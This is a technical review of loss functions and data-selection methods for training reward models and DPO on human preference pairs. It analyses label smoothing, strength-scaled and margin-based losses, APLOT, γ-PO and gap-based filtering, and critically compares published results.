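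| Label-smoothed | −0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d) | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

A negative number means that training narrows the gap even though the model ranks the pair correctly. The absolute size of the numbers in a row matters little, because tripling a loss for every pair has the same effect as tripling the learning rate. The ratios within a row show how hard a loss pushes on some pairs relative to others. A pair with a gap of −4 gets 8 times the push of a pair with a gap of 2 under the Bradley-Terry loss, about 400 times under the exponential loss, and only 1.4 times with a target margin of 3.

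### Hinge, exponential and squared error

The hinge loss, best known from support vector machines, is zero for any pair whose gap exceeds 1. In a linear model with a penalty on large weights, deleting every pair whose fitted gap is above 1 therefore leaves the solution unchanged. Some clear pairs still affect the fit, though. If only the refusal pairs inform the weight on refusal, the penalty shrinks that weight until at least some of those pairs have a gap of exactly 1, and these stop it from shrinking further.

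The exponential loss, which the classification method AdaBoost uses, has nearly the same push as the Bradley-Terry loss for pairs with large positive gaps, but its push on misranked pairs has no upper bound. At a gap of 4, one reversed label offsets the push of nearly 3,000 correct labels, compared with 55 under the Bradley-Terry loss. A few wrong labels on clear pairs can therefore dominate the fit.

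Squared error penalizes any deviation from a target gap, so it reduces gaps that exceed the target. IPO, a method Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023 for training language models directly on preferences, uses a loss of this kind. The target gap in IPO gets smaller as the developer strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Pairs never saturate under squared error. If the target gap is 2 for every pair, a pair with a gap of 6 has a push of −4, twice the size of a tied pair's push. In the earlier example of label errors, half the pairs have a feature difference of 1 and half have a difference of 6. With the same target, the pairs at 6 supply 36/37 of the curvature, so the fit gives them a gap of 2.1 and leaves the others at 0.35.

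The losses also differ in the gap at which training ends. The next table shows this gap, where the pushes balance, for the case in which many judges compare the same two responses and all their votes have the same strength rating.

| Loss | 55% prefer the winner | 75% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 | no limit |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Exponential | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.47 | no limit |
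| Squared error, target gap of 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Target margin, m = 3 | 1.55 | 3.70 | 5.89 | no limit |
| Strength-scaled | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 | no limit |
| Label-smoothed | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.82 | 2.20 |

Under the hinge loss, a narrow majority and an overwhelming one produce the same score gap, so the scores don't reflect the size of the majority. Squared error keeps that information but compresses the gaps for the largest majorities, which prevents the near-certain preferences that worried Xu and Kankanhalli.

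IPO's finite target doesn't guarantee a better model. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared IPO with DPO on four language models, averaging three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard. IPO tied with DPO on Mistral 7B, at 19.9%, but trailed it by 5.5 points on Llama 3 8B, 6.2 on Gemma 2 9B and 8.1 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The labels came from a reward model that picked the best and worst of five responses, so the data contained few of the contradictions that a finite target guards against.

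### Label smoothing reverses the push on clear pairs

Label smoothing treats every label as if it had, say, a 10% chance of being wrong. The push is then 0.9 − σ(d), which reaches zero at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and is negative at larger gaps. On average, reversing 10% of the labels at random would produce the same push. If 5% of the labels on a group of clear pairs are already wrong, smoothing lowers the limit on their gap from 2.9 to 1.8.

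Xie and colleagues describe smoothing as reducing the size of every update by the same amount. Their formula for the size of the gradient omits an absolute value, which obscures the change of sign. Above a gap of 2.9, the push from a smoothed pair is larger than that from an unsmoothed one, and in the opposite direction. At a gap of 4, it is −0.08 instead of 0.018, more than four times as large. Smoothing thus gives the clearest pairs more effect on the parameters late in training, but that effect limits the gap between their scores.

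### Two ways to use strength ratings

Smoothing and the hinge loss need only the usual label. If annotators also rate the strength of their preference, a developer can put the rating m inside the sigmoid as a target margin, as Llama 2's developers did in 2023, or multiply the loss by m. Wang and colleagues introduced the multiplied version, which they call Scaled Bradley-Terry. They point out that it amounts to training on strongly rated pairs more often.

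For a pair that annotators rated "much better", the three versions of the loss push as follows.

| Reward gap d | Plain | Target margin, m = 3 | Scaled, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Scaling and the target margin both triple the push at a gap of 1, but scaling pushes almost three times as hard as the target margin when the model has the pair badly wrong. Once the model has the pair clearly right, the target margin pushes over three times as hard as scaling.

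Wang and colleagues give a different reason for preferring the scaled version. At a gap of 1, the loss is 2.13 with the target margin and 0.94 with scaling. They argue that such a high loss on a correct prediction could drive the model away from it. But the parameters move according to the gradient of the loss, and at this gap the two gradients are nearly equal and both widen the gap. A stronger objection to the target margin is that it keeps giving weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by three points.

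Scaling and target margins also treat intensity differently when people disagree. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 80% of users slightly prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, and 20% badly need the information. Under the plain loss, the other content leads by 1.4 points. Suppose each majority vote has a strength of 1 and each minority vote a strength of 3. Scaling gives the majority a total weight of 0.8 and the minority 0.6, which cuts the lead to 0.3. Target margins increase the lead to 2.1, because a margin can't raise the push of a single vote above 1, and the minority's votes were already close to that limit.

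If four annotators slightly prefer one response and a fifth strongly prefers the other, scaling the loss by preference strength would reverse the order of the two responses only if a strong preference counted for more than four slight ones. Scaling also needs the individual votes, and Nvidia's filtering of HelpSteer2-Preference would discard the strong dissent.

### Results from HelpSteer2-Preference

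In 2024, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B reward models with all three losses on 6,766 pairs rated from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). They started some models from the ordinary language model and others from a regression model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings for individual responses. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Starting point | Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
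|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plain | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |
| Language model | Target margin | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.5 |
| Language model | Scaled | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | Plain | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 | 92.7 |
| Regression model | Target margin | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 | 93.0 |
| Regression model | Scaled | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 | 93.7 |

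The regression model scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons, and only the scaled loss improved on that score. From either starting point, the scaled loss also had the best result on Chat-Hard, where responses differ subtly. Giving clear pairs extra weight therefore didn't worsen results on subtle ones in this experiment.

The differences between the losses are small, about one point, and the way the researchers chose their models makes them harder to interpret. For each loss, they tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four saved versions of each model on RewardBench, and reported the highest score. All the losses benefited from this selection, but it adds noise to the comparison. When training started from the language model, the plain loss did best at the highest learning rate they tried, so a still higher rate might have improved its score.

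The advantage mostly vanished when Wang and colleagues put the same three losses into DPO. On Arena-Hard, the plain version scored 52.8, the version with the target margin 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9, each with an uncertainty of almost three points. On AlpacaEval 2, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. These differences are far too small to support a ranking, although Wang and colleagues conclude that scaled DPO performed best.

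### The same losses on other data

Xie and colleagues compared NormBT, their method of correcting for representation distance, with both strength variants and with smoothing. They trained on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and set m to the difference between the two responses' ratings.

| Loss | Gemma 2B: Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Average | Llama 3.2 3B: Chat-Hard | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
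| Plain | 40.35 | 75.41 | 72.25 | 49.89 | 71.70 | 74.70 |
| Target margin | 37.50 | 72.98 | 71.23 | 47.59 | 69.97 | 74.15 |
| Scaled | 38.38 | 78.09 | 72.53 | 45.83 | 72.81 | 74.84 |
| Smoothed | 37.72 | 72.28 | 69.95 | 49.78 | 72.52 | 74.39 |

They conclude that neither strength variant consistently improves on the plain loss, but this rests partly on the mistaken published average for the plain Llama model. With the corrected average of 74.70, the scaled loss is ahead of the plain loss on both models, by 0.3 and 0.1 points. Differences this small could easily be noise, since even the average over five pairs of runs in the same paper had an uncertainty of 0.6. The target margin and smoothing lowered the average for both models.

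On Chat-Hard, scaling lowered accuracy by 2 points for Gemma and 4 for Llama, whereas Wang and colleagues found a gain of about 3 points in HelpSteer2-Preference. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to noisy strength ratings. Unified-Feedback merges several datasets, so a rating difference of 2 may not mean the same thing throughout, whereas Nvidia's annotators all followed one set of instructions. But the base models are also more than twenty times smaller than Wang and colleagues', and their Chat-Hard accuracy was below 50% to begin with, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of rating quality.

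### Margins that adapt to the model

Two methods from 2025 set the target margin automatically, using the model's current scores instead of human ratings. They follow opposite rules.

In APLOT, Li and colleagues give larger margins to pairs that the model finds hard to tell apart. Within each batch, the program calculates a cost for every combination of a chosen and a rejected response, including responses to different prompts. With the default settings, the cost is

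½ × similarity + ½ × (1 − σ(score difference)),

where similarity compares the two representations. The program then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two groups at the lowest total cost, and sets each chosen response's margin to the cost of its matches.

A margin that depended only on the pair itself would have a modest effect. Two tied programs with a similarity of 0.95 have a cost of 0.73, and using that as the margin would raise their push from 0.50 to 0.67. A refusal pair with a gap of 4 and a similarity of 0.3 would get a margin of 0.16, which would raise its push from 0.018 to 0.021.

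The actual margin probably reflects the pair even less. A chosen response usually resembles its own rejected partner more than it resembles answers to other prompts, so a matching that minimises cost tends not to pair the two. The margin's scale is also unclear, because the program may use a different scale from the paper. The paper gives each of the N responses a share of 1/N in the matching, which would keep every margin below 0.01 in a batch of 128 and make the loss almost identical to the plain one.

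The reported gains are nevertheless large. Li and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback and took the baseline results from an earlier paper.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.8 | 37.3 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 97.2 | 37.5 | 56.8 | 72.7 | 66.1 |
| Smoothed | 91.6 | 39.0 | 53.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 |
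| APLOT | 97.2 | 42.5 | 80.8 | 72.2 | 74.1 |

The four APLOT scores average 73.2, not 74.1. More importantly, three fifths of the gain over the plain loss comes from Safety, where the comparison is typically between a refusal and a harmful answer, and the responses are far apart. On Reasoning, which contains many nearly identical programs, a fixed margin did just as well. One would not expect this pattern from a method that works by separating similar responses.

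A weak baseline may explain much of the Safety gain. Xie and colleagues trained the same base model with the plain loss on 40,000 pairs from the same source. It averaged 75.1 on Safety over five runs, 15 points above the baseline in the table. The training set-ups differed, however, because Li and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters. With Llama 3.1 8B and the Skywork data, APLOT scored 92.1 from scratch, slightly below the 92.5 of Skywork's own reward model.

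Li and colleagues also trained on 20,000 Skywork pairs with 20% label noise. Average accuracy over three test sets was 72.4% for the plain loss, 72.8% with smoothing, 74.0% with a fixed margin and 76.2% with APLOT. Most of APLOT's gain over the plain loss came from HHH-Alignment, where accuracy rose from 72.9% to 81.8%. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on MT-Bench and 0.3 points on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback.

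### Larger margins for larger gaps

Sun and colleagues do the reverse because, they argue, a small gap often indicates an ambiguous pair. Their method, γ-PO, gives a larger margin to pairs in which one response is clearly better. In their example, a user asks how to relieve stress from work. Choosing between weekend hikes and stretching at the office is a matter of taste, but talking to friends is plainly better than drinking more alcohol.

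The program sets the margins to lower the loss without moving them too far from equal margins for all pairs. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small, so ambiguous pairs end up with small margins and clear pairs with large ones. Suppose the usual margin is 1, and the program lowers it to 0.5 for an ambiguous pair with a gap of 0.2 and raises it to 1.5 for a clear pair with a gap of 3. The ambiguous pair's push falls from 0.69 to 0.57, and the clear pair's rises from 0.12 to 0.18. The ambiguous pair's push is still larger, but by a factor of about 3 instead of 6.

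The method trains language models directly. It can be added to DPO or SimPO, a DPO variant that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and already includes a fixed margin. The table shows the same average of three win rates as before.

| Base model | DPO | DPO with γ-PO | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40.7 | 42.0 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.9 | 21.0 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
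| Gemma 2 9B | 64.6 | 67.6 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.5 | 45.7 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

The gains appear in all eight comparisons, although some are no larger than the uncertainty of a single benchmark. They provide less support for the claim that the method protects against wrong labels. For Mistral, γ-PO improved SimPO by 2.1 points on the original data, but by 1.4 when Sun and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels and by 1.6 when they reversed 20%. This may be because the method reduces the weight of near-ties but leaves the most damaging wrong labels with almost their full weight. A reversed label on a clear pair usually produces a large negative gap, and at a gap of −3, lowering the margin from 1 to 0.5 reduces the weight only from 0.98 to 0.97.

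Sun and colleagues also describe γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Both methods reduce the push to separate near-ties, but for clear pairs, γ-PO's larger margin widens the reward gap while smoothing limits it. The formula meant to connect the two methods equates their loss values, and it gives a negative amount of smoothing whenever γ-PO lowers the margin of a correctly ranked pair.

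APLOT and γ-PO can both report improvements because a small reward gap has more than one cause. The gap between the correct and faulty programs may be small because the model hasn't yet learned to distinguish them, while the gap between the two suggestions for relieving stress may be small because neither is better. Giving the comparison more weight helps with the programs but mostly adds noise with the suggestions. A rule based only on the gap can't treat the two cases differently, because the model's scores are similar in both.

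### What strength ratings add, and what they cost

A human rating can distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose "slightly better" only for minor differences or matters of taste, and "much better" if only one answer was correct. The pair of programs would get a 3 and the suggestions for relieving stress a 1. About 43% of the pairs with a recorded winner were slight preferences. If all gaps are equal, scaling reduces their share of the total push to between 20% and 27%, depending on how many of the other pairs were rated 2 and how many 3.

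The slight preferences also follow a rule that has little to do with quality. Annotators had to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses. The plain loss counts such a label as much as one that prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, so scaling should weaken any preference for brevity the rule creates.

But strong ratings can reflect formatting as well as factual accuracy, because the instructions also allow "much better" for major formatting differences. In one published example, a user asks for a list with lower-case markers and one response uses capitals. The annotator mentions this before the factual errors in the same response. Scaling by rating strength therefore multiplies the weight on formatting as well as on facts.

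The source of the preference strengths also matters. Wang and colleagues tried deriving them from separate helpfulness ratings of the two responses instead of asking annotators to compare the responses. When training started from the regression model, the scaled loss scored 92.9 with the derived strengths and 93.7 with the direct comparisons. The regression model alone scored 93.0.

They also expect scaling to make training more robust, because annotators make fewer mistakes on strong preferences than on slight ones. The benefit depends on how much rarer mistakes on strong preferences are. In the earlier model with one feature and a true weight of 1, suppose annotators rate the ordinary pairs (x = 1) as 1 and the clear pairs (x = 6) as 3, even when they pick the wrong winner.

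| Loss | No errors | 5% of ordinary pairs reversed | 5% of clear pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Scaled | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Target margin | 1.61 | 1.49 | 1.06 |
| Smoothed | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Scaling slightly reduces the damage from label errors on ordinary pairs but adds to the damage from errors on clear pairs, which was already much greater. Target margins make the model overconfident when the labels are right, and in the last column this happens to cancel the effect of the errors. Smoothing shrinks the weight more than any of these errors do under the plain loss.

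Even accurate strength ratings don't correct for representation distance. The refusal pair and the pair of programs would both receive a 3, so scaling by the rating triples both pushes and leaves their ratio unchanged.

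## Do reward models learn better from clear or from ambiguous comparisons?

A developer can also leave a pair out of the training data instead of changing its weight in the loss. Experiments that do this suggest that clear pairs improve reward models. Models trained on pairs with large reward gaps usually do well, while models trained only on pairs with small or negative gaps often do no better than guessing. But small-gap pairs also have the most doubtful labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance comes from ambiguity itself.

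In a typical experiment, researchers use a first reward model to score both responses in every pair, and treat the gap between the scores as a stand-in for how clear the winner is to people. They then sort the pairs by that gap and train new models on different parts of the list.

### Keeping the pairs with the largest gaps

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a first reward model on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They sorted the pairs by the absolute difference between the scores this model gave the two responses. They then trained new reward models on subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90% of pairs, and on random subsets of the same sizes.

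To check that larger gaps meant clearer comparisons, they had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on more than half, and it agreed with the recorded label 83% of the time. Among the fifth with the smallest gaps, its verdicts all matched on fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the label less than half the time.

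On 1,000 test pairs, reward models trained on large-gap subsets were about as accurate as those trained on random subsets, but did better on what the paper calls calibrated accuracy, the average probability the model gives to the recorded choice. This number can rise just because a model becomes more confident. Suppose two models both rank 70% of pairs correctly, one with gaps of 0.85 and the other with gaps of 3. The average probability is 0.58 for the first and 0.68 for the second. But the first model's confidence matches its accuracy, and its average loss is 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the overconfident one.

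The more important evidence comes from language models that Lin and colleagues trained with these reward models. On 512 test samples, GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with the responses annotators had chosen. The table shows win rates in percent and, in brackets, the share of the data used.

| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
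|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1 | 64.8 | 61.5 (70%) | 69.9 (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 (40%) | 89.8 (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1 | 64.3 | 68.8 (60%) | 75.0 (50%) |

The table shows the best result for each method, so the subsets differ in size. In the full curves, which compare subsets of equal size, the large-gap subset won almost every time. The margin of 6 to 9 points in the table is probably more than chance, but a random 60% of the data also beat the full dataset by 4.5 points on Mistral, which suggests that single runs vary by several points.

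It is less clear why the language models improved when the reward models' accuracy didn't. Lin and colleagues credit the better data, but the scale of the scores may also have contributed. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If one reward model's scores are spread twice as widely as another's, the same penalty counts for half as much, so the language model changes more. Unless the training program rescales the scores, some of the gain could come from their wider spread.

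The filter also kept pairs with moderate gaps. For Mistral, the gap averaged 2.1 in the half it kept and about 0.5 in the half it dropped. At a gap of 2.1 the error weight is still 0.11, so a typical pair in the kept half was far from saturated. Win rates tended to fall when the filter kept less than half of the data, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the remaining preferences were too simple.

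Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument for the filter is weaker than their experiments. If many judges voted and a share p of them confirmed the label, the average loss would be −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d), which differs from the loss for a single label by (1 − p)d. They define the error as the mean square of this difference and split it into two factors, one that depends on p and one that depends on d. The factor for p is small if p is high and varies little between pairs, so they recommend large and consistent gaps.

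This split requires p and d to be unrelated, but the paper defines p as σ(d). Without the split, the difference is zero for a tie, rises to 0.28 at a gap of about 1.3, and falls to 0.07 at a gap of 4. By this measure, the exact ties that the filter removes first have no error. The calculation also assumes that the better response always wins. If the worse response sometimes wins, the average squared difference is d²p(1 − p), which is also the formula for the information a pair gives about a feature's weight. The pairs with the largest error by this measure, those with a gap of 2.4, are therefore also the most informative.

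### Training on each tenth of the data separately

A year earlier, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University had compared weak, middling and strong pairs more directly in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for every pair. They call this average gap "preference strength". It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher.

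In one pair with a gap of 9.2, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses, and the rejected one gives an address. In another pair, with a gap of 0.003, a user wants help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants.

GPT-4 also labeled the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps.

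They then split the training data into ten equal groups by gap and trained a separate reward model on each.

| Position in the ranking | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | worse than guessing |
| 20% to 40% | about the same as guessing |
| Highest 60% | much better than guessing |
| Highest 10% alone | good, but not the best of the ten |

All ten groups were the same size, so the number of pairs can't explain these differences. Training on the ambiguous pairs, whose gaps were near zero, barely improved the model on other pairs, even though a pair with a gap of zero has an error weight of 0.5.

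When a reward model trained on only the top tenth, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. These pairs are so consistent that the model can probably rank them all correctly with a simple rule, such as preferring refusals, and then keep widening the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. Label smoothing, which stops this widening, improved the result considerably.

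### What a filter removes

Wang and colleagues also reversed the labels in the lowest fifth, and a model trained on the reversed labels did much better. They take this to confirm that many of the original labels were wrong. But a signed gap measures how well a label fits the rest of the data, so sorting by it would give a similar result even if none of the labels were wrong.

In the earlier example, a long plan beat a short answer in 60 of 100 pairs that the model couldn't tell apart. The 60 pairs that the plan won have a gap of 0.4, and the other 40 have a gap of −0.4. A model trained only on those 40 would learn to prefer short answers and agree with 40% of new verdicts, even though no annotator made a mistake. The table shows what different filters do to these pairs.

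| Filter | Wins for the plan | Wins for the short answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Drop pairs with negative gaps | 60 | 0 | no limit |
| Reverse pairs with negative gaps | 100 | 0 | no limit |
| Drop all gaps between −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | undetermined by these pairs |

Filtering by the signed gap turns a mild majority preference into a unanimous one. Accuracy doesn't show this change, because a model that always scores the plan higher agrees with 60% of new verdicts whether it does so by 0.4 or by 10. GPT-4's low agreement with the most negative labels is better evidence that many were wrong, since GPT-4 wasn't used to sort them, though its judgments may still be biased toward what the majority prefers.

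Lin and colleagues avoid this by sorting on the absolute gap, which keeps pairs that the model confidently ranks against their labels. Their method has a subtler bias, because the first reward model trained on the same pairs it later scored. Suppose the rest of the data implies a gap of 1 between two responses, and training on the pair's own label shifts the gap by 0.5 toward the response the label prefers. The gap grows to 1.5 if the label agrees with the rest of the data and shrinks to 0.5 if it disagrees. Wrong labels would therefore be concentrated among the small gaps, which may explain why GPT-4 disagreed with most labels there.

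Lin and colleagues also tried the reverse filter, which keeps the pairs with the smallest gaps and drops the clearest ones. The resulting reward models were less than 50% accurate. If training had effectively ignored the clear pairs, dropping them would have made little difference. Dropping the small-gap pairs did not visibly reduce accuracy, and it improved the language models. The small-gap pairs have error weights close to one half, so they strongly affected the parameters, and at least part of that effect must have been noise.

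These experiments remove large parts of the data at once, so they don't measure what a single clear pair contributes. If thousands of refusals in a dataset teach the same lesson, a developer could probably delete many of them without making the reward model worse, as long as enough remain.

### When labels are consistent

Wrong labels can't be the only reason clear pairs help. In experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, a fixed reward model supplied all the labels, so no label contradicted that model's scores. The experiments used best-of-N, in which the two responses typically differ more in quality when N is larger.

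They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated several responses to each prompt, and trained only a final linear layer. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs, with 16 responses generated per prompt, was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with two responses per prompt, but it required twice as many generated responses (32,768 instead of 16,384). When there were few pairs, pairing the best response with the worst, which widens the difference further, worked better than pairing it with a random one.

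The advantage disappeared as the dataset grew. With few pairs, the estimated scores are rough, and errors can reverse the order of two responses more easily when their scores are close. With many pairs, the scores are precise enough to order close responses too, and covering all kinds of comparison matters more, which a large N does less well. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. No such reversal appeared with the UltraFeedback prompts. Pukdee and colleagues suggest this is because only the synthetic test drew its pairs evenly from all possible responses.

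### The test decides what counts as better

Pukdee and colleagues also varied the mix of responses from which they drew pairs, keeping N at 4 and averaging the results over ten runs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the test separates harmful responses from acceptable ones, accuracy rose when they sampled more low-scoring responses and fell when they sampled more high-scoring ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the test compared a correct solution with the highest-scoring wrong one. Sampling more high-scoring responses lowered accuracy there too, because most of the sampled responses already scored about as high as the correct solutions, while the wrong solutions in the test scored much lower.

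They explain this by the effect in the earlier example with 50 added responses. Extra responses that fall between the two kinds compared in the test help by widening the fitted gap between those kinds. A reward model for blocking dangerous answers may therefore need different pairs from one for grading proofs, however clear or ambiguous the pairs are.

Results also depend on the labels in the test set. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary reward model with three versions trained with the labels of negative-gap pairs reversed or softened. On the original validation labels, the ordinary model scored higher than the other three, and its accuracy peaked at about 4,500 training steps. On validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, its accuracy fluctuated, while the other three were steadier and scored better overall. If the test set contains the same kinds of mistake as the training set, removing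 the mistakes from training can lower the test score even when the model has improved.

These models differed mostly on validation pairs with small or negative gaps and performed about equally well on the clear pairs. A test made only of clear pairs would therefore have shown little effect of filtering in either direction.

*RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model on difficult pairs only after the model has learned from a broader set. The model is generative, meaning that it writes out its judgment instead of returning a number. Ordinary supervised training uses 50,000 pairs from a pool of 109,000. Reinforcement learning then uses 5,000 boundary pairs, which the model judged correctly in two to six out of eight attempts. This leaves out pairs that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

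The pool includes programs with deliberate bugs, each paired with a corrected version. As with the correct and faulty programs discussed earlier, the model can score the two versions almost equally even though one is clearly better. A filter that drops all pairs with small score gaps would remove these pairs along with the ambiguous ones.

### Difficult pairs in DPO

More experiments use DPO, but they measure a different outcome, the quality of the answers that the trained language model writes. The gap between two answers is the difference in their implicit rewards, which researchers calculate from that model's own probabilities.

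In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) define a difficult pair as one with a high loss under a model that hasn't trained on it. They split the data in half, trained a DPO model on each half, and used it to score the pairs in the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged each pair's three losses. Because each model scored only pairs it hadn't trained on, a pair's own label couldn't influence its gap, unlike in the reward-model experiments.

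The difficulty of a pair was fairly stable across training runs. In 40 runs with four models and different subsets of the data, the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order. A pair's average loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with its place in that order.

The researchers then trained Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. All four models performed better when trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, or the easiest 60% of the Argilla data, than on the full dataset. When the models trained on all pairs in order from easy to difficult, performance rose and then fell once they reached the difficult pairs.

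Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs aren't mostly mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of the Argilla pairs, training still went badly. But reversing labels only helps if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of those roughly 2,800 labels were wrong, reversing them all would raise the number of errors from 840 to 1,960. The test rules out a majority of wrong labels, but not a large minority. Difficult pairs also did more damage on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain more wrong labels.

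Their own explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. For Qwen 2.5 models trained on the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to use rose from 64% with 3 billion parameters to 81% with 14 billion. If wrong labels were the only problem, one would expect the best share to be about the same for both sizes. These figures are approximate, since they come from the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, but they suggest that some pairs are difficult only for small models. A 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with pairs ranked by a 3-billion-parameter model than with its own ranking.

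### A second group gets different results

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the same filter in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. Both groups compared their models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, but Pang's group used a newer judge, GPT-4.1. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one that corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The table shows the results for training on UltraFeedback, first with plain DPO and then with only the easiest half of the pairs.

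| Base model | Study | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Gao and colleagues | 15.1 → 27.1 | 12.5 → 28.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Gao and colleagues | 18.2 → 24.9 | 15.5 → 25.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Pang and colleagues | 5.1 → 3.9 | 4.7 → 5.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pang and colleagues | 9.4 → 8.9 | 16.8 → 30.4 |

In the second study, filtering nearly doubled Llama's raw win rate but didn't improve the length-controlled one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses. If the longer response usually wins, a filter that keeps the pairs whose labels a model can predict would favour length, because it would remove many of the pairs in which the shorter response won. The same thing happens to the plan and the short answer when a filter drops negative gaps.

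The judge also makes a large difference. The plain DPO model for Llama appears to be the same published model in both studies, yet its length-controlled win rate is 18.2% in one and 9.4% in the other. Some of the second study's runs may also have failed for other reasons. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, the filtered model won 1.1% of its comparisons, compared with 20.3% for plain DPO.

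### Do difficult pairs contain anything useful?

Pang and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by the difference between its two responses' ratings, which a language model had assigned when UltraFeedback was built. They divided the pairs into three groups by this difference, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 8B on each set with DPO. Performance was best with the largest differences and worst with the smallest. Because the three sets were the same size, this comparison is fairer than one between half of a dataset and the whole.

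They attribute the damage to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses. The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response's log-probability has changed relative to the rejected one's. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 15, the loss falls, although the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely. This happens most easily when the two texts are similar, because lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other.

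A separate reward model doesn't have this problem, because lowering both scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them. Some of the harm that difficult pairs cause in DPO may therefore not occur in reward modelling.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, trains with DPO on the easier pairs, from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 most difficult pairs, which teaches the model to reproduce the chosen response. The table shows how Llama's win rates vary with the number of pairs used for supervised fine-tuning.

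| Pairs used for supervised fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO, random order) | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| 7,387 | 14.4 | 36.7 |
| about 18,700 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| about 30,700 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

MixDPO's advantage depends on the benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the same Llama model won 16.6% of its comparisons after MixDPO training and 20.4% after plain DPO. The advantage also depends on using only the most difficult eighth of the data in the supervised stage. When half of the data went into that stage, the raw win rate fell below the model's 10.2% before any preference training. Many pairs with modest rating differences were therefore useful to DPO.

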